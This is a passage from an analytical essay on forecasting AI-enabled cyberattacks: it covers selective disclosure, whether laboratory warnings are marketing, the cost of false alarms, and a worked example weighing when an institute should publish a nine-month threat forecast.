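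*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) describes the same problem in medicine, where doctors who suspect that a company has withheld unfavourable results discount what its experts tell them. Experts are more believable if they can commit in advance to how they will collect evidence and to revealing all of it. A forecaster could do this by announcing its tests beforehand and publishing reassuring results as readily as alarming ones. Readers would still need a way to check that it had kept its promise. Even among 4,209 clinical trials legally required to report their results, only about 41% did so within the year allowed.

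### Are laboratories' warnings marketing?

Critics suspect that AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their models to make the models sound powerful. The blogger cablepull, in *The genAI Safety Cry-Wolf Problem*, complains that a laboratory can control the evidence, framing and timing of a warning, leaving regulators with no neutral test. Axios notes that the laboratories have warned of extraordinary danger for years while their business has grown enormously.

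A company's warning can be true even if the company profits from it. Outside testers largely confirmed Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview, for example. Holding back a product is also an expensive way to advertise it, but exclusivity can make a product more appealing, so the expense doesn't prove that a company is sincere.

The criticism is strongest when a company announces a danger that nobody else can examine. An independent tester with access to the model and a private set of questions could confirm the result without giving attackers the materials. Zero-knowledge proofs can sometimes help too, but the bugs in Google's checking program show that the program itself has to be checked. Forecasts are harder to verify than test results because a tester can't confirm what the next model will do. A public record of the company's earlier forecasts would help readers judge new ones.

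### The cost of false alarms

Waiting for certainty is also dangerous. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much evidence before regulating leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, and that people made such demands in the debates over tobacco and fossil fuels. *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, an opinion piece in the Oman Observer, similarly criticises institutions that ignore weak signals because acting on them seems alarmist.

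Sensible warnings will often be false alarms. Suppose preparing for an attack would cost a hospital $50,000 and save it $1 million if the attack came. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 5%. If a forecaster warns the hospital whenever the chance is just over 5%, no attack will follow about 19 in 20 of those warnings, even though the hospital was right to act on each one.

Readers may stop listening after false alarms. If a tenth of those still listening stop after each one, only 59% will remain after five. The forecaster can slow this loss by stating the probability clearly and asking for precautions in proportion to it. If a hospital has $1 million at stake, spending $5,000 to check its backups is worthwhile at a 0.5% chance of losing that money, but spending $400,000 to replace a system makes sense only above 40%. A hospital that has only checked its backups won't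 feel very cheated if nothing happens.

Companies that sell security products gain from false alarms and suffer little of the harm. Officials can have the opposite incentive, since a false alarm may embarrass them immediately, while a warning they withhold may never become public. Readers should therefore ask what a forecaster would lose by overstating a threat and by understating it.

### An example with nine months' notice

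Suppose the institute expects that in nine months, AI models that anyone can download will be able to break into ordinary business software without expert help. Developers in several countries are working on such models, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The institute therefore decides to try to reduce the harm.

The institute estimates that 10,000 organisations use software that such a model could attack. Of these, 1,000 have systems they can't fix. The other 9,000 would finish preparing at a steady rate over four months, so if they start only when attacks begin, they will be open to attack for an average of two months. The institute can privately brief the 500 largest of them through the national cyber security agency.

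The institute also asks security companies what attackers know. The companies say that criminals have begun to try AI models but have no good way of testing them. The institute guesses that publishing the forecast would bring attacks forward by one month, or by three months if it included its test method.

If the institute publishes today, it expects that 20% of the organisations able to prepare will do so. If it waits three months, the agency can first build a free program that shows owners which systems to update or replace, and the institute expects 35% to prepare. The table gives the result of each choice in organisation-months. An organisation-month is one organisation open to attack for one month.

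| Choice | Exposure avoided | Exposure added | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brief only the 500 largest organisations | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Publish the forecast and test method today | 3,600 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Publish only the forecast today | 3,600 | 1,000 | 2,600 |
| Build the program, then publish only the forecast | 6,300 | 1,000 | 5,300 |

The institute should therefore brief the agency now, help it build the program, and publish the forecast, without the test method, in month 3. Waiting until then does no harm, because owners who prepare will finish by month 7 and attackers will arrive in month 8. The institute could state the risk separately for organisations that prepare and those that don't, so it doesn't have to guess how many will listen. It could also ask an independent tester to confirm its results, and set dates for repeating its tests and publishing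 the new results.

The nine-month estimate is uncertain. Suppose it depends on how quickly the computing power needed for a given ability is falling. Kembery cites an estimate that language models become twice as efficient every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 13 months. If the nine months scale with that range, they could be anywhere from about 6 to 14. The institute should still wait for the program if the figure is six months, but it should publish the forecast immediately if attackers would have the capability within about 5.4 months, or if a new model does much better than expected while the agency is still working.

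Someone who attends the briefing could also leak the test method. The institute would then have to publish at once, and the net benefit would fall to 600. Waiting is better than publishing the forecast today only if the chance of such a leak is below about 57%. The institute can lower that chance by giving the method only to people who need it.

If more than about 35% of organisations had systems they couldn't fix, the institute would do better to brief only the 500 largest, provided those could still prepare, because publishing would expose too many organisations to earlier attacks. The break-even share involves the same trade-off, but it compares publishing with silence rather than with a private briefing.

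Readers' trust also matters. If the institute also published its test method in month 3, about 49% of the organisations that could prepare would have to do so to offset the extra help to attackers. The independent tester might persuade nearly as many without helping attackers. But if criminals already had an equally good method, publishing the institute's would not help them further, and readers could check the forecast for themselves.

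The institute's approach would change most if only one company planned to release such a model within the next two years. The institute could then try to prevent the capability from arriving, and it should speak to the company and its government first. A conditional forecast would suit them best, because it would show what is likely to happen if the company releases the model freely and if it waits. If the company refused to wait, the institute would still have time to warn everyone else.
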